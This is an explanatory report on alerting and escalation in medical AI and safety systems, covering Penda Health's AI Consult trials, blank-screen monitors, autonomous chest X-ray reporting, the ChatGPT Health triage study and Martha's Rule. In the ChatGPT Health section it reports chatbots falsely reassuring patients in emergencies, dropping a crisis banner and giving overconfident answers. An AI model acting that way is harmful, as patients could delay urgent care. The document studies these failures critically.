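AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes, shows how graded alerts work in daily practice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who train through three years of study and an internship and provide most primary care in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

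| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, with a message the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Clinicians can leave their decision unchanged even after a red alert, and a yellow alert can help them find a problem they had missed. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow message prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

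Korom and colleagues explain that red is for cases with a high probability or severity of harm, and conclude that red alerts are likely to be correct. That follows when the probability is high, but not when only the severity is, because a severe harm can be unlikely. Penda also instructed the model to give a red alert when data on vital signs were missing, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them. The interruption is reasonable, but the colour alone doesn't show whether the plan is dangerous or the tool lacks the information to judge it. A separate class of alert for missing data, like the standard's technical alarms, would make that clear.

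### Adjusting the thresholds

The model doesn't give a numerical score that Penda could set a cutoff on, so Penda set the thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of each alert colour. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. Many of these requests for detail were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too much change in how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't perform.

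The software around the model caused some unnecessary alerts. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software treated this as leaving a field and checked the unfinished notes again. This could produce one red pop-up after another until engineers changed the trigger. The tool had also slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, and Penda reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Response time matters because advice is awkward to follow after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient.

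An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60 percent of visits. Penda audited 100 responses and found none unsafe. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 7.8 percent of them. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful response in 100 would be less than one in 1,000. The paper's reviewers may have used a stricter definition of harm than Penda did.

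Clinicians often ignored the tool, leaving their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all encounters. But they did not reliably reject its harmful recommendations, since 67 of the 115 appeared in their final notes.

### The 2025 quality study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. For the other half, the software checked notes without displaying anything, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

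Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. At first, this share was 35 to 40 percent both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40 percent among the rest.

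The measure is a flawed target because a clinician can clear a red alert either by improving the patient's care or by adding to the notes whatever detail the model checks for. However, in the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red also fell, from 45 to 35 percent. This suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems, or at least to avoid triggering alerts. Training can therefore reduce interruptions without a higher alert threshold.

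108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

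The ratings also show how well the colours separated good decisions from bad ones. The table gives the share of visits with an error, by the colour of the last check:

| Last colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours ranked the visits in the right order for diagnosis and treatment, but carried almost no information about the choice of tests. Clinicians could ignore yellow messages, yet more than half the visits left in yellow for treatment contained an error.

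All these results depend on what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes alone. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60 percent of patients gave no answer.

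OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of its employees were also authors. Blinding the physicians reduced the risk of biased ratings, but the company still had an interest in the result. The headline total of 39,849 visits appears to be wrong. The paper's two groups add up to 39,579, while OpenAI's page gives the AI group as 20,859 visits instead of 20,589, probably because someone swapped two digits. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

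### The 2026 trial

Independent researchers had a larger role in the cluster-randomised trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in designing, analysing or reporting the trial.

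The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included cases where patients returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care, had a missed diagnosis or died. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it.

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw and adjusted figures can differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group was larger, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The 23 percent decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan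 Public is the adjusted estimate, not a fall in the number of cases.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also rated 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74 percent higher for the diagnosis and 71 percent higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in several more specific measures, including correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

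The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 20 percent, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Bad advice can explain only a small part of the failure to follow alerts fully. The 92 percent is not the alerts' positive predictive value, however, because appropriate advice may still not warrant an interruption.

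### Why better ratings did not mean fewer failures

The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 percent. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, his colleague Alastair Denniston adds that many primary care patients recover without much treatment, so better decisions may change few outcomes.

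The university describes the tool as safe, but according to the paper, the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms, and similar results in the two groups do not establish equal safety.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with a different tool at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient, wrote a plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently and compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

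Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Their role differed from that of Kenya's clinical officers, so the result may not apply to Kenya, but it is a good reason not to treat ratings of notes as a measure of patients' health.

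Both Kenyan studies compared AI Consult with no displayed advice. Neither compared its three colours with a single level of alert, so it is unknown how much the grading contributed. In the 2025 study, the red pop-ups had little effect on how many visits ended in red until Penda began coaching clinicians, so a hospital that copied only the colours might not get the same results.

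## What silence or a normal result tells the user

In the 2025 study of AI Consult, physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick. Most monitors show no visible message at all when they have no alert, so users have to work out for themselves what the silence means.

### Four meanings of "no alert"

If a ward tool shows no sepsis alert for a patient, one of four things has happened:

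- Checked and absent. The tool had the data it needed, and the patient does not have sepsis.
- Checked and missed. The tool had the data, but the patient has sepsis and the score stayed below the threshold.
- Not checked. The tool does not cover this patient, perhaps because it works only for adults.
- Not able to check. The tool covers the patient but lacks usable data, such as a blood count.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 5 percent of them have sepsis whether or not the tool can assess them. The tool covers 800 patients and has no blood count for 100 of those. Among the 700 it checks, it raises 100 alerts and catches 21 of the 35 patients with sepsis. The screen is blank for the other 900:

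| Meaning of the blank screen | Patients | With sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checked and absent | 586 | 0 |
| Checked and missed | 14 | 14 |
| Not checked | 200 | 10 |
| Not able to check | 100 | 5 |
| All blank screens | 900 | 29 |

When the screen is blank, the chance of sepsis is 2.3 percent for the 600 patients the tool checked and still 5 percent for the 300 it did not. The average across all 900 is 3.2 percent, so a nurse might conclude that a blank screen is mildly reassuring, but it carries no information about the unchecked patients. Those 300 include 15 of the 29 patients with undetected sepsis, and a more accurate model would not find any of those 15 because the tool never checked them.

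The tool cannot distinguish the first two meanings, because it would have raised an alert if it had recognised the missed cases. For these, it can only report how often its negative results are wrong. It can identify the patients to whom the last two meanings apply, because it has a list of whom it covers and can detect missing data. A display therefore needs at least three states: checked with nothing found, not checked, and unable to check.

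### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania thought a condition had been checked when it had not. According to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened on 28 March that year when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed ten seconds later, but it stuck open.

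A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators assumed that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command to close, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the system's cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

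The operators had indirect evidence that the valve was open, because the pipe beyond it was hot, but they attributed the heat to a small leak that had kept the pipe warm for some time. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install a direct indication of the valve's position.

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when a warning system cannot check for the condition it is meant to detect. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot then raised the nose until the wings stalled, meaning they could no longer produce enough lift.

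The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, and the computers treat their readings as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, as it was by then. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right way to correct the stall, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

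The silence was only part of the problem, because the crew had not responded effectively to the first 54 seconds of warning. The BEA recommended that regulators review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds. Rejecting the readings made sense, because airflow sensors are unreliable when little air is passing over them. But pilots heard the same silence whether there was no stall or the stall warning was unavailable. A medical system that rejects a poor recording and then displays nothing has the same flaw.

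### When AI wrongly calls an X-ray normal

Radiologists usually see the image themselves, so they could correct an AI that wrongly reports it as normal. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan to look for lung cancer. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, the researchers gave them invented AI results, including a wrong "normal" for four of the patients who needed a CT scan.

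| Session | Share of those patients the radiologists missed |
|---|---:|
| No AI | 2.7% |
| AI result shown and kept in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| AI result shown, then deleted | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% |

The box may have helped because an AI that marks suspicious areas gives radiologists something to check, though it had nothing to mark in these four cases. The percentages are imprecise because each row covers only 24 readings (six radiologists for each of four X-rays). But the radiologists had already seen the images in the first session, which should have made later misses less likely, so the direction of the effect is convincing.

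Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists, grouped by experience, mammograms with an AI's suggested risk category. When the suggestion was right, all groups chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was correct 46 percent of the time and the least experienced group 20 percent. Not all the wrong suggestions were "normal", so the experiment shows how strongly advice can influence a reader, but not how many cancers readers would miss because of a false "normal".

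### Letting AI sign off normal chest X-rays alone

One response is to stop asking radiologists to confirm the AI's normal results. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality.

One argument for doing this is that radiologists also miss abnormalities. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial tool on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. The AI flagged 99.1 percent of these, while the original hospital reports identified 72.3 percent. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8 and 93.5 percent. The gap may exaggerate the radiologists' errors, because a radiologist answering a doctor's question about pneumonia may leave out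 a minor or long-standing finding.

The AI achieved its sensitivity of 99.1 percent by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have reduced the radiologists' work by less than a tenth. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, one of them critical, so 7.7 percent of its 130 "normal" results were wrong, which is much less comforting than the sensitivity.

A less cautious setting saves more work. A 2024 study by Plesner and colleagues, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, found that another tool could clear 52.7 percent of normal X-rays while flagging at least 98 percent of abnormal ones. At a setting where the AI and the hospital reports missed the same share of abnormal X-rays, the AI missed critical findings in 2.2 percent of the abnormal X-rays and the radiologists in 1.1 percent. The same miss rate can hide more dangerous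 errors, so a hospital needs to know what an AI misses as well as how often.

Removing the radiologist also removes the main way to discover those errors. If a hospital re-read 300 of the X-rays its AI had signed off and found no critical misses, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. A radiologist may also notice conditions that are not on the AI's list of findings, which go unchecked when the AI reads alone.

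The Danish evidence supports a trial of sign-off at a very cautious setting, with radiologists still re-reading a large sample. It does not support the less cautious settings that would save most of the labour, because both studies used past X-rays and neither followed patients whose doctors acted on a result that no radiologist had seen.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Chat systems can reassure people in words as well as by silence. The best-known evidence is the finding, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of emergencies. The supplementary data from Ramaswamy and colleagues show that this figure comes from only 64 of the study's 960 responses, all about two illnesses:

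| | Too little urgency, with test results and vital signs | Too little urgency, symptoms only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In all 33 of these errors, the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. When the researchers later added cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system sent all 128 new cases to the emergency department. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of 17 percent. These error rates don't estimate how often the system fails in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses.

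ChatGPT Health's explanations show how the false reassurance arose. The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and a raised carbon dioxide level, which can be an early sign of failing breathing. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could speak in full sentences and was "not using accessory muscles, which is reassuring". Difficulty speaking and use of accessory muscles are signs of a later, more severe stage, so their absence did not show that the patient could safely wait. In the ketoacidosis case, the errors occurred only when the message included test results, and the system described some of the normal values as reassuring.

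Normal test results may also have suppressed a warning for people with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with crisis line details. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when no test results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were given, although the tests had no bearing on the person's risk. Across seven such scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and no more often when the person had identified a method. Users could not treat a missing banner as a sign of lower risk.

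The study also tested how the advice changed when a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the advice changed from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. In the published peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 21 of these 40 changes, which include the eight without the remark, were toward less urgent care. The remark clearly made the advice less stable, but the evidence that it made the advice less urgent is weak. It had no significant effect on clear cases, and only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe.

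Users could not have relied on the system's stated confidence to find its errors. That confidence averaged 79 percent for correct answers and 76 percent for wrong ones, and it did not predict accuracy once the researchers allowed for differences between cases. Similarly, in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), almost 96 percent of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent.

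### The reply from Fraile Navarro and colleagues

The prompt in the ChatGPT Health study instructed the system to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask questions. One of the paper's reviewers objected that real patients do not write this way and that the system might hedge more in an open answer. The published paper acknowledges the limitation but argues that the tidy descriptions made the task easier, so real-world performance would probably be worse.

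In March 2026 Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued that the format had caused the failure. They tested five leading models on 17 scenarios and found that accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher when the messages were written as a patient might write them and the models could answer freely. Three of the models recommended the emergency department in their own words but chose the matching letter in at most 24 percent of forced-choice answers. However, the scenarios were new and written by a language model, and the patient-style messages left out some measurements, so the format was not the only difference.

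Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a later version of the same paper, then repeated the test with the original 60 cases and six models. This time they kept the facts the same and varied the wording and the answer format separately:

| Wording | Answer | All cases correct | Emergencies given too little urgency |
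|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Free answers to natural messages did worst, the opposite of the first result, and the paper withdraws its general claim that natural interaction rescues triage. But the 50 percent figure depends on how the researchers scored the free answers. Many told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test was abnormal or unavailable. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", so the two AI judges scored this advice as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. None of the free answers scored lower than C.

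A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers considered 20 of them safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once, and asthma accounts for 28 of the original 33 errors. This shows that the official answer is debatable, but one physician's review of a sample weighted toward difficult cases does not establish that the advice was safe.

The replication has other limits. It tested several companies' underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself, and its emergency figures come from the same two illnesses. The models also answered afresh in each format, so their advice may have changed, not just their wording. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore conclude that the measured error rate depends on the format, but do not claim that the models would triage patients well. The results undermine the 52 percent as a general failure rate. They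 also leave no good reason to assume that real conversations would be worse, as the original paper did, or better.

### Whether a conversation would prevent the errors

OpenAI's main objection was similar. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the system for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. It added that access was limited and that it was still improving the system's safety before a wider release.

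This defence works only if the system asks for the missing facts. In the replication, 37 percent of free answers contained a direct question, and 60 percent made some of the advice depend on information the model did not have. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested this more directly with 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They rebuilt real consultations so that the patient revealed the facts in up to three stages, and judged what each model told the patient to do at each stage.

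When a model needed more information before giving advice, it asked first only 19 percent of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5 percent. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away. Hua and colleagues point out that early reassurance may stop a person from mentioning a fact that would have changed the advice. For example, someone told to monitor a dizzy spell may never mention that one arm feels weak.

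These figures probably understate how often the models ask questions. GPT-5.5 labeled each reply as a single action, so a reply with both advice and questions could count as advice. One of the two human reviewers agreed with its label for only 85 percent of the replies they checked. The models also never received answers to their own questions, because each stage gave them a prepared summary of what the patient had disclosed.

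Real users may not supply the missing facts either. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls real-world triage the litmus test for such systems and discusses the ChatGPT Health results alongside a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues. In the randomised study, 1,298 members of the British public used one of three older models, or their usual sources, to decide what to do about a written medical scenario. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent and chose the right level of care no more often than people without a model.

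No study has yet settled how ChatGPT Health performs in conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test conversation of several turns, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance. This test would show whether a system asks the right questions, but only a study with real users could show whether people answer them.

### What a negative message should contain

A negative message should specify what the system looked for, which data it used, how recent they are, how often such results are wrong and which changes call for a new check. For a chest X-ray that an AI has signed off alone, with error rates from the first Danish study, it might read:

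> The AI found none of the 12 conditions it looks for on the chest X-ray taken at 09:10 today. It did not look for rib fractures or compare earlier X-rays, and no radiologist has read this one. In a test at four hospitals, about 8 in 100 results like this missed an abnormality, and about 1 in 100 missed a critical one. Worsening breathlessness, coughing up blood or new chest pain needs immediate medical help, even after this normal result.

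The error rate has to be the share of negative results that are wrong, not the share of abnormal X-rays that the AI misses. It also has to come from similar patients, because it depends on how common abnormal X-rays are. In the Danish study, 72 percent of the X-rays were abnormal, and 77 in 1,000 negative results were wrong. If only 10 percent had been abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made about 4 in 1,000 negative results wrong. A hospital with no figure of its own should state that the error rate is unknown.

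The changes that prompt a new check must appear early enough for someone to act on them. One of ChatGPT Health's replies about ketoacidosis advised emergency care if the patient developed persistent vomiting, but by the physicians' standard the patient already needed emergency care. Such a warning gives the user a reason to wait for a worse symptom. If the urgency depends on a fact the user can supply now, the system should ask for it before reassuring the user.

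A ward monitor has room for much less text, but one line can still distinguish between states that would look the same on a blank screen: "Sepsis check 14:00: no signs found", "Sepsis check not available for under-18s" or "No sepsis check since 11:20: blood count missing". The time lets a nurse notice a result that is out of date, including one from a monitor that has stopped working. The line should stay on the screen without a sound or pop-up, because interrupting staff with every negative result would add to alarm fatigue. When a check becomes impossible for a high-risk patient, however, the system should also alert someone who can restore the missing data or examine the patient.

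## Getting a warning to someone who can act

A message such as "No sepsis check since 11:20: blood count missing" helps only if it reaches someone who can get the blood count done or examine the patient. Escalation means sending a case or fault to a person with the authority and resources to act, with a time limit and a next step if that person does not respond.

### From detection to action

Suppose a ward tool monitors a patient whose blood pressure is falling. The warning has to pass through several links:

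| Link | Complete when | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The tool registers the fall | The cuff has come off |
| Routing | The software addresses the warning to the right person | It picks the nurse from the previous shift |
| Receipt | The warning reaches that person's phone | The phone has no signal |
| Acknowledgement | The person confirms having read it | The nurse is busy with another patient |
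| Action | Someone examines or treats the patient | The nurse cannot prescribe the treatment |
| Next recipient | The software contacts someone else when the time limit passes | The list has only one name |

Small failure rates add up along the chain. If each of the first five links works 95 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, 77 in 100 emergencies lead to action. Contacting a second person whenever the first does not receive or acknowledge the warning raises that number to 85. The gain is much smaller if both people's phones depend on the same network.

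Acknowledging a warning shows only that someone has seen it. In the 2026 trial of AI Consult, clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts but fully followed only 20 percent of those that the panel examined. Software that stopped its timer when a clinician acknowledged an alert would have counted all of them as handled. A ward could instead set one time limit for acknowledging a warning, say five minutes, and another for recording what staff did in response.

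### Reporting a fault that has no name

A named fault usually comes with a known response, but an engineer or nurse who receives an unidentified one has to work out what to do. The message therefore needs more detail. For the cooling circuit described earlier, whose readings matched none of the listed faults, it might read:

> The scanner's cooling system has a fault, and the cause is not yet known. At 14:30 the flow was 24 litres a minute (expected 20), the pressure was 2.3 bar (expected 3.0) and the water leaving the scanner was 30°C (expected 25). A blocked filter, a leak before the scanner, a chiller failure or one broken sensor would not produce this pattern alone. An open bypass valve or an electrical fault affecting all three sensors is still possible. The water temperature has risen 3°C in 30 minutes and at that rate will reach the 36°C limit at 15:30. Finish the current scan and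 do not start another. If the duty engineer does not acknowledge this message by 14:40, it will go to the site manager.

The message gives the expected values beside the readings so that the engineer can look for a pattern that the software does not recognize. It rules out only causes that the measurements contradict, because an engineer is unlikely to recheck a cause that the system has wrongly excluded. It also leaves open the possibility that the sensors are wrong.

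How fast a fault develops determines how long the software can wait for each person to respond. The water will reach its limit in 60 minutes. If the repair takes 30 minutes and the engineer needs 10 to arrive, someone has to accept the job within 20 minutes, so the software can try two people in turn and give each 10 minutes to respond. A fault developing twice as fast would leave no time to wait for an acknowledgement, so the software should contact everyone at once.

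The instruction to start no more scans is a holding action, a step that limits harm while the cause is unknown. A holding action has to be safe under every explanation that is still possible. For a patient with unexplained low blood pressure, repeating the measurement and watching the patient continuously are safe whatever the cause. Giving a large amount of fluid is not, because it helps if the patient is bleeding but can do harm if the heart is failing.

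### Martha's Rule

Hospital staff can already call a rapid response team without naming a disease. In England, a programme called Martha's Rule also lets patients and families ask for an urgent review.

The programme takes its name from Martha Mills, a 13-year-old girl who developed sepsis during a hospital stay and died in 2021. Her family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition, but their warnings did not lead to the action she needed. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* reports that a coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if she had been moved to intensive care earlier.

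NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) describes three components. Staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse, and respond to the answer in a structured way. Any member of staff who thinks a deteriorating patient is not getting a response can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review. Because the reviewer comes from another team, the request does not depend on the people who have already failed to act.

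Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) advises callers to explain what has changed, when it began, whom they have told and why they are still worried. They don't have to diagnose the problem or prove that anything is wrong. A machine should report similar information about a fault it can't identify.

Penningtons Manches Cooper reports the latest NHS England totals, which cover September 2024 to July 2026. Hospitals recorded 19,177 calls, of which 5,660 (30 percent) related to acute deterioration. Of those 5,660 calls, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment. About one in six of all calls changed the care of a deteriorating patient.

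The more detailed figures from NHS England run to March 2026 and show large differences between callers:

| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff calls were the most likely to concern deterioration, but families made most of the calls, so they reported more than twice as many such cases as staff did. Over a third of the remaining calls raised another clinical concern, such as a medication problem or a delayed investigation, and a similar share were about communication, so these calls were not simply false alarms.

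The programme also seems to reach patients whom routine monitoring misses. English hospitals combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score. NHS England has pre-call scores for 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these calls (81 percent), the score was too low to trigger a review. Yet 69 percent of those low-score calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

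NHS England concludes that the early warning score would not have identified these patients' needs. That is probably true at the time of the call, but some scores might have risen at the next set of observations. The data also cannot show how much earlier the call brought help or whether it changed the outcome. NHS England publishes the figures as management information and advises against using them to compare methods of escalation.

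In the other 439 calls, the score was already high enough to trigger a review, so a more sensitive score would not have helped these patients. Someone still phoned, perhaps because the usual response was late or absent, or because the caller was dissatisfied with it.

The number of calls is still small. LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England* reports that the highest monthly total so far was 1,678, in July 2026, or about eight for each of the 221 hospital sites. NHS England plans to extend the rule to every emergency department by March 2028, after a pilot in seven trusts that produced 69 calls and needed no additional clinical staff. Low awareness may be part of the reason for the low use. An interim evaluation at three hospitals found that awareness and access for people who find it harder to speak up both needed to improve.

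### What prescribers want from an escalation

AI systems that act on their own raise the question of when they should stop and call a clinician. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would allow AI systems to qualify as prescribers, and Utah is piloting AI renewal of prescriptions for 192 drugs. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians with prescribing rights about AI that prescribes without a clinician reviewing each decision. Three quarters were physicians, most of the others were nurse practitioners, and 86 percent of all respondents already used AI at work.

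Few wanted such a system. Support was at most 5 percent for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5 percent for patients without complex conditions and 14 percent for patients with such conditions.

The survey then described a mechanism that halts the AI and sends the case to a clinician when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. When asked how much this affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4 percent of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. LaRocco and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians consider escalation necessary. However, someone who opposes AI prescribing under any conditions could truthfully give the same answer. Because support was low at the start, many of the 67.4 percent may not accept AI prescribing even with the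 mechanism.

Respondents also rated the safety of two systems on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as a system that never escalates. The system with "calibrated" escalation averaged 3.71 and the "uncalibrated" one 2.06. On average, then, they considered unreliable escalation less safe than none, perhaps because it would make people less watchful. But the survey's definition described the threshold without explaining calibration, so some respondents may have reacted mainly to the labels.

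No single option for who should set the threshold received a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and other oversight bodies together received 59.5 percent of the choices, and AI companies received 5.3 percent.

The most useful results for designers concern what the clinician should see after an escalation. The survey presented two reasons for low confidence. Either the evidence did not favour any of several defensible drugs (aleatoric uncertainty), or the training data contained few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty). The survey did not use either term.

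| Preferred screen | Several defensible drugs | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60 percent of these clinicians said that the two sources of uncertainty called for fundamentally different approaches. LaRocco and colleagues argue that a system should show no recommendation when its uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, because the recommendation would have no validated basis and clinicians might follow it anyway. The survey only partly supports this, since no majority favored abstention and more than a third still wanted to see the options. A real system would also have to identify which kind of uncertainty was present, and current methods often fail to separate the two.

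For the questions on liability, respondents imagined a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug prescribed by AI. They rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5 in four scenarios. In two scenarios, the AI had low or high confidence but neither disclosed it nor escalated the case. In the other two, the AI disclosed its confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why.

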